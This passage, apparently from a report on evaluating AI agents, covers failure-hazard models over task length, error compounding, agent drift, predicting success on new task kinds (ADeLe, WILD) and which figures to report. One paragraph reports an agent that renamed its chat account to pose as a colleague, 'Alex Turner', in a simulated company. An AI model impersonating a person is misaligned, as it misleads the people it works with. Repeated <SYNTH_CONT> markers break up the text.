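The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, and that this effect is stronger in people.

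The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. The three curves below are for an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k=0.6$ | Logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |

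The constant hazard model gives the highest estimates of success for tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and the lowest for longer tasks. The Weibull and logistic curves are hard to tell apart except at very high success rates. With the slopes in the table, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four, and Ord gives a case where they differ by a factor of 20. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, while Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, and the data aren't sufficient to choose between them.

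### Two more data sets

A constant hazard also fits results from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that require some programming. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) sorted 50 problems into six groups by the times of the five fastest people to solve each one. For the median of 22 model set-ups, Ord's curve explained 92% of the variation between the groups. GPT-5.4's half-life on this curve was 4.07 hours, close to its 50% horizon of 4.28 hours on a logistic curve.

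This is weak evidence about how agents fail. Each fit uses at most six points, because Holmes and Schmitt dropped groups with no successes. Dividing the problems into eight groups instead of five moved GPT-5.4's half-life from 3.8 to 5.0 hours. They also point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on one insight, after which little can go wrong. If a constant hazard fits even these problems, a good fit on other tasks doesn't show that an agent's work is a long series of equally risky steps.

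*Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models on 396 tasks and claims that success falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that take humans up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer ones.

The claim depends on how much longer the long tasks are. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those between 30 minutes and two hours. The paper assumes the longer tasks are about four times as long, which predicts a success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, and so it reports a shortfall. But even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a five-minute one. A ratio of six predicts 19%, and the true ratio must be larger for most of the tasks. If task length is measured by how long people take, the model did better than a constant hazard predicts.

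The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a score that gives partial credit, the models fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software between the shortest and longest tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on documents. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25, so a single hazard per minute cannot describe both.

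### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 0.2% chance of failure per minute of human time, and half are hard, with a 2% chance.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Square of the rate in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
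| 30 minutes | 94% | 55% | 74% | |
| 1 hour | 89% | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 79% | 9% | 44% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 62% | 1% | 31% | 19% |
| 8 hours | 38% | 0% | 19% | 10% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, each rate in the fourth column would equal the squared rate in the fifth. The actual rates are higher, and the relative gap widens, because the agent's successes on long tasks are almost all on easy ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail at each step as a task proceeds.

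Medical statisticians know the problem well. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes two groups of patients, each with a constant death rate. Their combined death rate falls over time because the lower-risk group makes up a growing share of the survivors. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Such a curve is therefore not enough to show that the hazard changes within a task. A published result falls into this class if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

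Zhao also lets the hazard change within tasks. The hazard has the same Weibull shape $k$ in every task, but each task's difficulty multiplies it by a constant factor. A logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is then compatible with any $k$ of at least $\beta$, so a slope of 0.8 could come from a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had convinced Ord.

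### What repeated runs add

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so they contain information that a single run of each task lacks. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. In the table above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 79% of the time if the task is easy and 9% if it is hard. The average is 44%, the same as for single runs of two-hour tasks. For other shapes, Zhao shows that

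$$\text{pass}^2(t)=S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big),$$

where pass^2 is the chance that two runs both succeed.

For the logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of two hours, pass^2 on two-hour tasks would be 33% if $k$ is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant, and 43% if $k$ is 2. When runs of the same task agree more often, more of the variation comes from differences between tasks, and the hazard must rise more steeply within each task to produce the same overall curve.

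In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome, as GPT-5's results showed. For the typical leading model, succeeding twice in a row on a task was about as likely as succeeding once on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. With a constant hazard, the factor would be two, so this points to a rising hazard. In Zhao's main analysis, the 95% intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in METR's original data and for nine of the ten in Time Horizon 1.1.

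The result is not robust. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the intervals excluded a constant hazard for three of the five models in the original data and none of the ten in the newer data. Runs that METR launched together might also agree because of a shared technical fault. When only runs from different batches were compared, the result held for all five models in the original data, but in the newer data it held for only three of the five models with enough such runs. However, none of the main analyses showed any sign of a falling hazard.

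### Are the first steps of a long task as easy as a short task?

Even with repeated runs, researchers can estimate the hazard within tasks (the risk of failing at each point, given no failure so far) only by assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as the same work set as a separate task. They can't confirm this assumption from METR's data, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the agent completed it.

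Suppose an agent completes 80% of its 24-step tasks and 50% of its 48-step tasks. Perhaps 80% of the long runs were still correct after 24 steps, and the agent lost 30 percentage points in the second half. Or perhaps the longer tasks were harder from the start, so only 60% of the runs were still correct after 24 steps, and the agent lost 10 points after that. Both cases produce the same final results. Zhao proves that if such results are compatible with the early steps being equally easy in short and long tasks, no statistical method can use those results to rule out that possibility.

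To test the assumption, Zhao used a task in which every step has a known answer. The model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies it by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another. Each problem has a short and a long version, and the short version is exactly the first half of the long one. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 problems eight times each at 24 steps and at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. It did worse on the long version of 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

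Two more experiments with new problems found drops of 9.5 to 14 points for the same model. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, rarely failed at these lengths, so Zhao doubled the lengths. The model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 points less often in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task. In 69 of its 800 long runs it gave no usable answer, and these counted as failures. The drop would still have been at least 22.8 points if the model had got the first 48 steps right in all 69.

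Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results, and compared this with a version that had short lists and the same instruction. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 points, more than the total drop of 9.5 in that experiment, because the added instruction seemed to help slightly. Asking for more steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, or about 54%, and asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than usually causes trouble for language models.

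When the assumption fails in this direction, the hazard appears to rise more steeply than it does. One method gave a shape $k$ of 4.2 for Qwen3-8B when applied within the runs of 48 steps. The same method gave 7.45 when applied to final results at several lengths, which is the form horizon data would take.

The hazard rose on this task, at least for some problems. If it had been constant or falling, the average chance of 48 correct steps across problems would have been at least the square of the average chance of 24. In the pilot it was 50 points below that square. This comparison uses only the long runs, so it doesn't depend on whether short and long tasks are equally hard at the start.

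These experiments tested two small open models, without tools, on one kind of arithmetic. They don't show that the early steps of a four-hour programming job are harder than those of a one-hour job. That seems plausible, since long jobs tend to have more files and longer instructions, but nobody has measured it. Until someone does, we can't tell from METR's results whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task.

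### How errors build up during a run

Sinha and colleagues studied execution separately from planning and knowledge. Their prompt contains a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Five of the seven models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

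The success rate per turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Much larger models remained almost perfectly accurate in a long conversation that contained no errors, but they also did worse after errors. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent.

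Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that answer without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their answers was not enough. Models that reason can still do worse on longer tasks, as both models in Zhao's experiments did.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, which would correspond to a constant success rate of 99.99% per step, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could complete no more than six. These models are from 2025, and a sum is a lenient test because a model can add the numbers in any order.

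Mistakes also seem to follow one another when agents use real software. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, email and databases. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee defined each task's usual solution path as the tools that appeared in more than half of its successful runs. After a call to a tool outside this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Successful runs stayed closer to the path than failed runs of the same model on the same task, but the difference was detectable only after about three quarters of the run.

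Lee concludes that agents drift gradually rather than fail through one wrong turn at the start. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before the visible failure. Despite the apparent contradiction, both findings can be true, because an agent with a false belief may go on using the usual tools for a long time.

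In one published run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended. After sending the message, it made no new mistake that a test of short tasks would have caught. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

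Lee estimates that an operator could raise success from 44.9% to 53.7% by restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the path after three quarters of the work. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that each new run stays as close to the path as a successful run does. An ordinary new run in these 515 pairs succeeds only about 49% of the time, so half of the predicted gain may not appear. Each restarted run would also have to repeat the first three quarters of the work.

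### Checkpoints and tasks at two lengths

An evaluator can test whether short-task results carry over to a longer task by running the same task at two lengths. The long version has to begin with exactly the steps of the short one, with the same correct results and scoring. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a checkpoint, usually the end of the short version, and then records whether each run is correct both there and at the end.

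Suppose a company wants an agent to clean a set of customer records and then load them into a new system. It prepares 40 sets of records and runs each version five times per set.

| | Correct after cleaning | Correct after loading |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning only | 180 of 200 (90%) | |
| Loading only, from correctly cleaned records | | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Whole job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

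Multiplying the two short results gives 81%, but the agent completes only 60% of the whole jobs. At the checkpoint, cleaning has succeeded in 80% of the whole jobs, compared with 90% when tested on its own. If no run recovers from bad cleaning, loading succeeds in 120 of the 160 runs where cleaning succeeded, or 75%, compared with 90% on its own.

To check that the drop in cleaning isn't due to chance, the company compares the two versions for each set of records. Zhao's test randomly swaps the labels "short" and "long" within each set thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is as large as the real one. A benchmark that already repeats its runs needs little extra work. It can use different tasks at each length, as long as they begin with comparable steps and someone records the result at the checkpoint.

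Another version of the test can separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of a longer job. The company gives the agent all the files and instructions for the whole job but asks it to do only the cleaning. If success drops to about 80% again, the extra material is causing the drop, and the agent should receive only what it needs for the current stage.

The company could also split the job and have someone check the cleaned records before a new run loads them. In the example, this would raise the success rate from 60% to 81%. Letting the agent retry the cleaning whenever the check fails would raise it further. Zhao similarly found that when Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting number, its failure rate returned to the level of the first 24 steps.

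The new run has to start from a result that someone has verified. Wang and colleagues judged that restarting from the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again.

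## Testing whether a result carries over to another kind of task

A company whose agent handles refunds reliably may want to use it for warranty claims as well. The agent may perform differently on those, even though both jobs involve reading customers' messages and looking up orders. The company can describe what each kind of task demands and use those descriptions to predict the agent's success on warranty claims. It can check this method on kinds of task it has already tested, by leaving out all results for one kind and predicting them from the rest. It can then compare the predictions with a simple guess, such as the agent's overall average.

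### Rating what a task demands

Two tasks with the same label can require very different things. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although all four benchmarks are supposed to test reasoning. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain the differences by rating what the questions require. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but it requires knowledge of natural and applied science, which OlymMATH Easy hardly needs.

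The ADeLe method rates the demands of a text task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general skills, such as understanding text, logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to formal science. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it takes. The work scale rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human time, the basis of METR's horizons, is only one of the 18 demands. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

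Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and a written rubric describes every level with three examples. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a question at level $l$, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers did not calibrate the levels on real people, and one of their illustrations doesn't fit this rule. Most schoolchildren can solve the well-known puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, but the researchers suggest level 4 for it, which would mean that only one person in 1,000 can solve it.

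GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 by hand. Where their ratings differed widely, they agreed on a level. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, while a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 0.74. They needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 ratings, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. A company can apply the same rubrics to its own requests, but it should check a sample by hand.

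The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues expected a good test of a skill to include questions that require widely varying levels of that skill and little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. In a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning, for example, the demands that varied widely were for knowledge of applied and social science. A model's score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle another task that requires logic.

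### Reading an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit an S-shaped curve and take the level at which success falls to 50% as its ability. For natural science, 3,785 questions qualified, and Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. Like a 50% time horizon, this is a midpoint, so the model still fails some questions at level 3 and solves some at level 5. The 18 abilities form the model's profile.

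Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands can show where failures are likely. The DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2 and 1, well within the model's range, while questions in OlymMATH Hard often demand level 4 or 5. If the model's quantitative ability fell to 3, its GSM8K score should hardly change, but a fall to 1 would lower it a lot.

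A profile does not depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike factors and indices calculated from many models' scores. But it requires enough suitable questions, and only about 300 qualified for the scale on understanding other people's minds. A company should therefore not rely on that scale to decide whether an agent can handle upset customers.

### What the 88% means

For ADeLe's main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models instead of using the profile. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate the model's probability of success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. They judged the predictors mainly by discrimination, the measure applied earlier to agents' stated confidence, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

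Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained two rival predictors that did not use ratings. One was a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, and the other used word vectors, which are numerical summaries of the words. Their 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gives the results for each model. The columns in the results table show how far the new questions were from those used in training.

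| Model and predictor | New questions, same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demand ratings | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned Llama | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, word vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| o1, demand ratings | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1, fine-tuned Llama | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| o1, word vectors | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Either model, its own average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

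An evaluator has to leave whole kinds of task out of the training data, because a test that leaves out only single questions can miss a failure to carry over to other tasks. Word vectors, for example, discriminated well on new questions from familiar tasks but were worse than guessing on new benchmarks. They had presumably captured which topics a model did well on in the training benchmarks, and those associations were misleading elsewhere.

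Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure probably refers to the discrimination scores of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model, which were measured on new questions from tasks the predictor had been trained on. On new benchmarks, the scores were 0.83 and 0.82. Discrimination also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o would solve every question would be right 71% of the time but have a discrimination of 0.5.

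Suppose a model fails 30% of its tasks, and a company can check only the 30% of tasks with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for solved and failed tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a discrimination of 0.88 would let the company catch about 70% of the failures. At 0.75, the average for new benchmarks across the 15 models, it would catch about 54%, compared with 30% if it chose tasks to check at random.

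For o1, the strongest model tested, the demand ratings did barely better than the fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks. The other reasoning models also had values of about 0.7. These results matter because the leading models of 2026 all reason before they answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the range of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. Both explanations are plausible, but no one has fixed either problem and rerun the test.

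The ratings had a clearer advantage in calibration. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. For a company that wants to know how often an agent will succeed on warranty claims, calibration matters more than ranking the individual claims. But ADeLe's questions are short, text-only and have a single correct answer, and the models didn't have to work through a job in steps to answer them. The predictions also cover only single attempts, so they don't show whether a model that solves a task once will solve it again.

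### Predicting from a few results

An evaluator who already knows how other models did on a task needs very few results from a new one. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, a data set they call WILD. They used item response theory with one general ability and a few narrower ones:

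$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\alpha_x\left(\theta_g+\sum_c K_{xc}\theta_c-\delta_x\right)\right]}.$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the model's general ability, $\theta_c$ is its ability in the narrower area $c$, and $K_{xc}$ is how much question $x$ draws on that area. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, $\delta_x$ is the difficulty and $\alpha_x$ is the slope, but here each question has its own values.

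In each of 20 trials, the researchers estimated the questions' properties from 55 models. Each of the other ten models then answered questions from some tasks, and the researchers predicted its average score on 112 tasks it had not attempted. After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. One factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation between models, in line with the correlations between benchmarks described earlier.

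Some of that error is unavoidable, because the researchers compared each prediction with the model's results on only 128 questions per task. If a model's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate on 128 questions will differ from that by about 3 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

Choosing the questions well greatly reduced the number of tokens needed. The program used the model's earlier answers to choose each question, picking the one likely to be most informative about the tasks to be predicted. Reaching an error of 7 points took 141,000 tokens this way, and only 22,000 when the program also considered how many tokens each question would use. Choosing only the questions that used the fewest tokens worked badly. Spreading a fixed number of questions over more tasks helped. With about 1,000 questions, however, an ordinary regression for each task did better than the more elaborate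 method.

The tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that they were new to the ten models; 55 other models had already attempted every question. Nobody could use this method to predict results on a company's warranty claims until several models had tried them. Many of the tasks were also closely related, since 57 of the 163 are subjects within one exam, MMLU. Predicting a model's score in virology from its answers on anatomy is much easier than predicting its success at a different kind of work. The researchers left out tasks at random, and ADeLe's results suggest that leaving out whole benchmarks would have been a harder test.

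Qwen2-Math-7B, which its developer specialised in mathematics, was the hardest model to predict from 16 questions. A few general abilities describe a typical model better than a model trained for a particular purpose, so predictions for a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own refund requests should have larger errors. WILD is also limited to short tasks. Its main analysis excludes reasoning models, though a small trial with one, Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy.

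### Six kinds of request and a seventh

The choice between the two methods depends on whether models have already been tested on the task. A company that has run ten models on its warranty claims can estimate how well an eleventh will do from a few dozen results, as in WILD. If it has never tried a model on the claims, it has to start from what handling them requires.

Suppose the second company has tested its agent on 200 requests of each of six kinds. It rates every request on the demands that seem relevant, such as finding the right rule, doing arithmetic, handling an unusual case and understanding what the customer wants. It then leaves out one kind at a time, fits a predictor to the other 1,000 requests and forecasts the agent's results on the kind it left out.

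| Kind left out | Actual success | Average of the other five | Most similar kind | Forecast from demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 96% | 80% | 92% | 93% |
| Cancellations | 92% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Refunds | 90% | 82% | 92% | 91% |
| Invoice corrections | 84% | 83% | 90% | 86% |
| Rebookings | 76% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Complaints | 60% | 88% | 76% | 78% |
| Average error | | 12.0 points | 6.3 points | 5.0 points |

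The forecast based on demands is much better than the overall average, but only slightly better than copying the result from the most similar kind of task. Most of the benefit comes from finding a similar kind, which the company could do without any statistics.

All three methods overestimate success on complaints by at least 16 points. Complaints are the only one of the six kinds of task that require the agent to judge what would satisfy an angry customer. So the company can use the forecast for warranty claims if their ratings resemble those of refunds and invoice corrections. It should not use the forecast for requests for more time to pay, because those are more like complaints.

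A small pilot can then reveal a bad forecast. If the company expects 88% success on warranty claims and tries 50 of them, 11 or more failures would contradict the forecast. That many failures would occur only about 3% of the time if the forecast were right, but 92% of the time if the true success rate were 70%.

The average success rate may carry over even if consistency doesn't. If 88% of single runs succeed, the chance that a claim succeeds four times in a row could be anything from 60% to 88%, depending on how often the same claims fail. The company should run each of the 50 claims four times and compare pass^4 with its value for refunds.

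### Software horizons and other domains

METR's time horizons are based on a narrow range of tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 consist of 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five research-engineering projects, and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this narrow range, but suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon in software may be capable in many other areas, because abilities in different areas have been correlated in the past.

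METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The 50% horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes, while those for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecast based only on software tasks would have been far too optimistic about an office assistant that has to click through forms.

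Growth rates were more alike. Horizons for computer use doubled about as fast as those for software but lagged about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a two-year lag is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the measured gap. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in two years, compared with 64 for software. Applying a fixed discount to a software horizon therefore doesn't give the horizon for another domain.

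These levels date from early 2025. Since then, leading models' time horizons on software tasks have grown from under two hours to about a working week, and computer use has very probably improved as well. The size of the original gap is also uncertain because, for benchmarks with only a total score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as it does in software. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Much of the gap may therefore reflect one weak skill, which better tools could fix without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

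### Tasks that hardly get harder with length

A horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder. METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% each time the length doubled. The clearest case was video, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, METR estimated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which doesn't mean that it could do 1,000 minutes of human work.

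METR measured these tasks by the length of the video, not human time. A person can skip through an hour of film and answer in a few minutes, and METR found no data on how long people took. To check whether long irrelevant stretches explained the result, it used only the length of the parts needed for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling, which was indistinguishable from zero. Likewise, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that something other than human time may be the better measure of difficulty for physical tasks, too.

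A study of office work found a similar result, even though it used estimates of human time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, turned more than 6,000 work tasks from a US government database into short written cases and had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long the work would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

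By that standard, 60% of the answers succeeded, and making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found that it was four times as steep. On that curve, making a task ten times longer would lower the success rate from 60% to 34%.

| Human time | Predicted success in the study of office work |
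|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% |
| 100 hours | 50% |

Taken literally, the curve gives an average model from 2023 to 2025 a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, compared with GPT-5's horizon of two to four hours on METR's tasks. The same curve implies an 80% horizon of less than a minute. The horizon is a poor measure of what the model can do when the curve is this flat, as it is on the flat stretch in METR's data.

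Growth rates have the same problem. The length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while their failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both rates reflect the same improvement, from about 60% to 70% success on 90-minute tasks between spring 2024 and summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates, which is also the better measure for buyers.

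The type of job doesn't explain why the result differs from METR's. In computing and mathematical jobs, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by about 7 points, nearly the same as across all jobs. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work and health care, length made no detectable difference. Mertens and colleagues also rule out two other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data left its curve almost as steep, and errors in the estimated times could explain the gap only if people's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5.

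They suspect that the tasks themselves differ, and the design of their test supports this. GPT-5 wrote each case in about 150 words with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A job that normally takes 20 hours may include meetings, document searches and several drafts. A single written answer leaves most of that out, so the long tasks may have lost much of what makes them hard. Most answers were well below the word limit, so the limit is a less likely cause.

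### Untidy work and a manager's verdict

Real work is less tidy than these cases. Customers leave out order numbers, documents contradict each other, or a colleague has to approve something. Mertens and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on opening files, using software or communicating repeatedly with other people. Workers confirmed that the remaining cases were realistic, but the 60% success rate is still for tidy work. METR expects benchmarks in general to be easier than real tasks in the same field, partly because developers can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score, but it does not know how large the difference is.

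A company can measure how untidiness affects the agent's success on its own requests. For example, it could give the agent 100 past warranty claims twice, once as they arrived and once with missing facts added and irrelevant ones removed. If the agent succeeds on 88 of the tidied claims and 70 of the originals, untidiness lowers its success rate by 18 percentage points. In that case, a score from tidy benchmark tasks doesn't apply to the claims as they arrive, even if the demands look the same on paper.

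The standard for success can matter just as much. In the study of office work, the success rate for the same answers fell from 60% to 49.7% when workers counted only those at least as good as an average colleague's, and to 27% when they required better work than that. The workers judged each answer as a whole, whereas most benchmarks automatically check for particular features. The study had roughly one rating per answer, so it can't show how often two managers would disagree.

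Moving from an automatically graded benchmark to work that a manager judges changes both the task and the standard. To separate the two effects, a company can have managers review some of the benchmark results. If a refund agent passes the automatic check 90% of the time but managers accept only 75% of the same results, 15 points of any later drop may come from the stricter standard alone. This review matters most for work without a clear right answer, such as the AI evaluations that METR asked recent models to design.

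### Conditions for assuming consistency

A company may assume that an agent will be about as consistent on a new kind of task as on an old one if all the following conditions hold.

| Condition | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The new tasks demand the same skills, at levels the company has already tested | Some ratings lie outside the tested range, or the tasks need something new, such as reading images |
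| Forecasts for kinds left out of the calculation were accurate enough for the purpose | The forecast badly misses a similar kind, or does no better than the agent's overall average |
| The model, scaffold, tools and reasoning setting stay the same | Failures come from a new tool, like the missed mouse clicks in OSWorld |
| The new tasks arrive in the same state as the tested ones | The agent does much better once someone has tidied up the request |
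| The same standard decides what counts as success | Managers reject results that the automatic check accepts |
| If the forecast uses task length, longer tasks are harder in both kinds | Short and long tasks have about the same success rate |
| In a pilot, repeated runs agree as often as they did on the old tasks | The average matches the forecast, but pass^4 is clearly lower |

If one condition fails, the old result may still help the company choose which agent to try first, but it no longer shows how often that agent will succeed. The company needs to retest with the new tool or stricter standard if that is what changed, or run a full test on the new kind of task if it makes an unfamiliar demand.

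The evidence for these conditions is uneven. ADeLe's tests support the first two for short questions, and the comparisons by METR and by Mertens and colleagues support the condition on task length. None of these studies predicted how often repeated runs would agree on a kind of task it had left out. A company that needs the same claim handled correctly every time therefore still needs the pilot, even if every other condition holds.

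## Reporting results for different uses

Once a company has finished a pilot, it has to decide how to use the agent, and different decisions depend on different figures.

| Use | Figures to report | Figure most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended work, such as paying refunds | Pass^k, failures by severity, results on the user's own tasks | The average on a public benchmark |
| Work that a person reviews | Success rate, cost of a review, whether stated confidence separates right from wrong | Pass@k |
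| Search with a cheap checker, such as code with tests | Pass@k, cost per attempt, how often the checker accepts wrong results | Pass^k |
| Judging whether a model could do something dangerous | The best result that skilled testers can get from the model | The success rate at default settings |
| Tracking progress over several years | An index or a time horizon, with its uncertainty | The score on one nearly solved benchmark |

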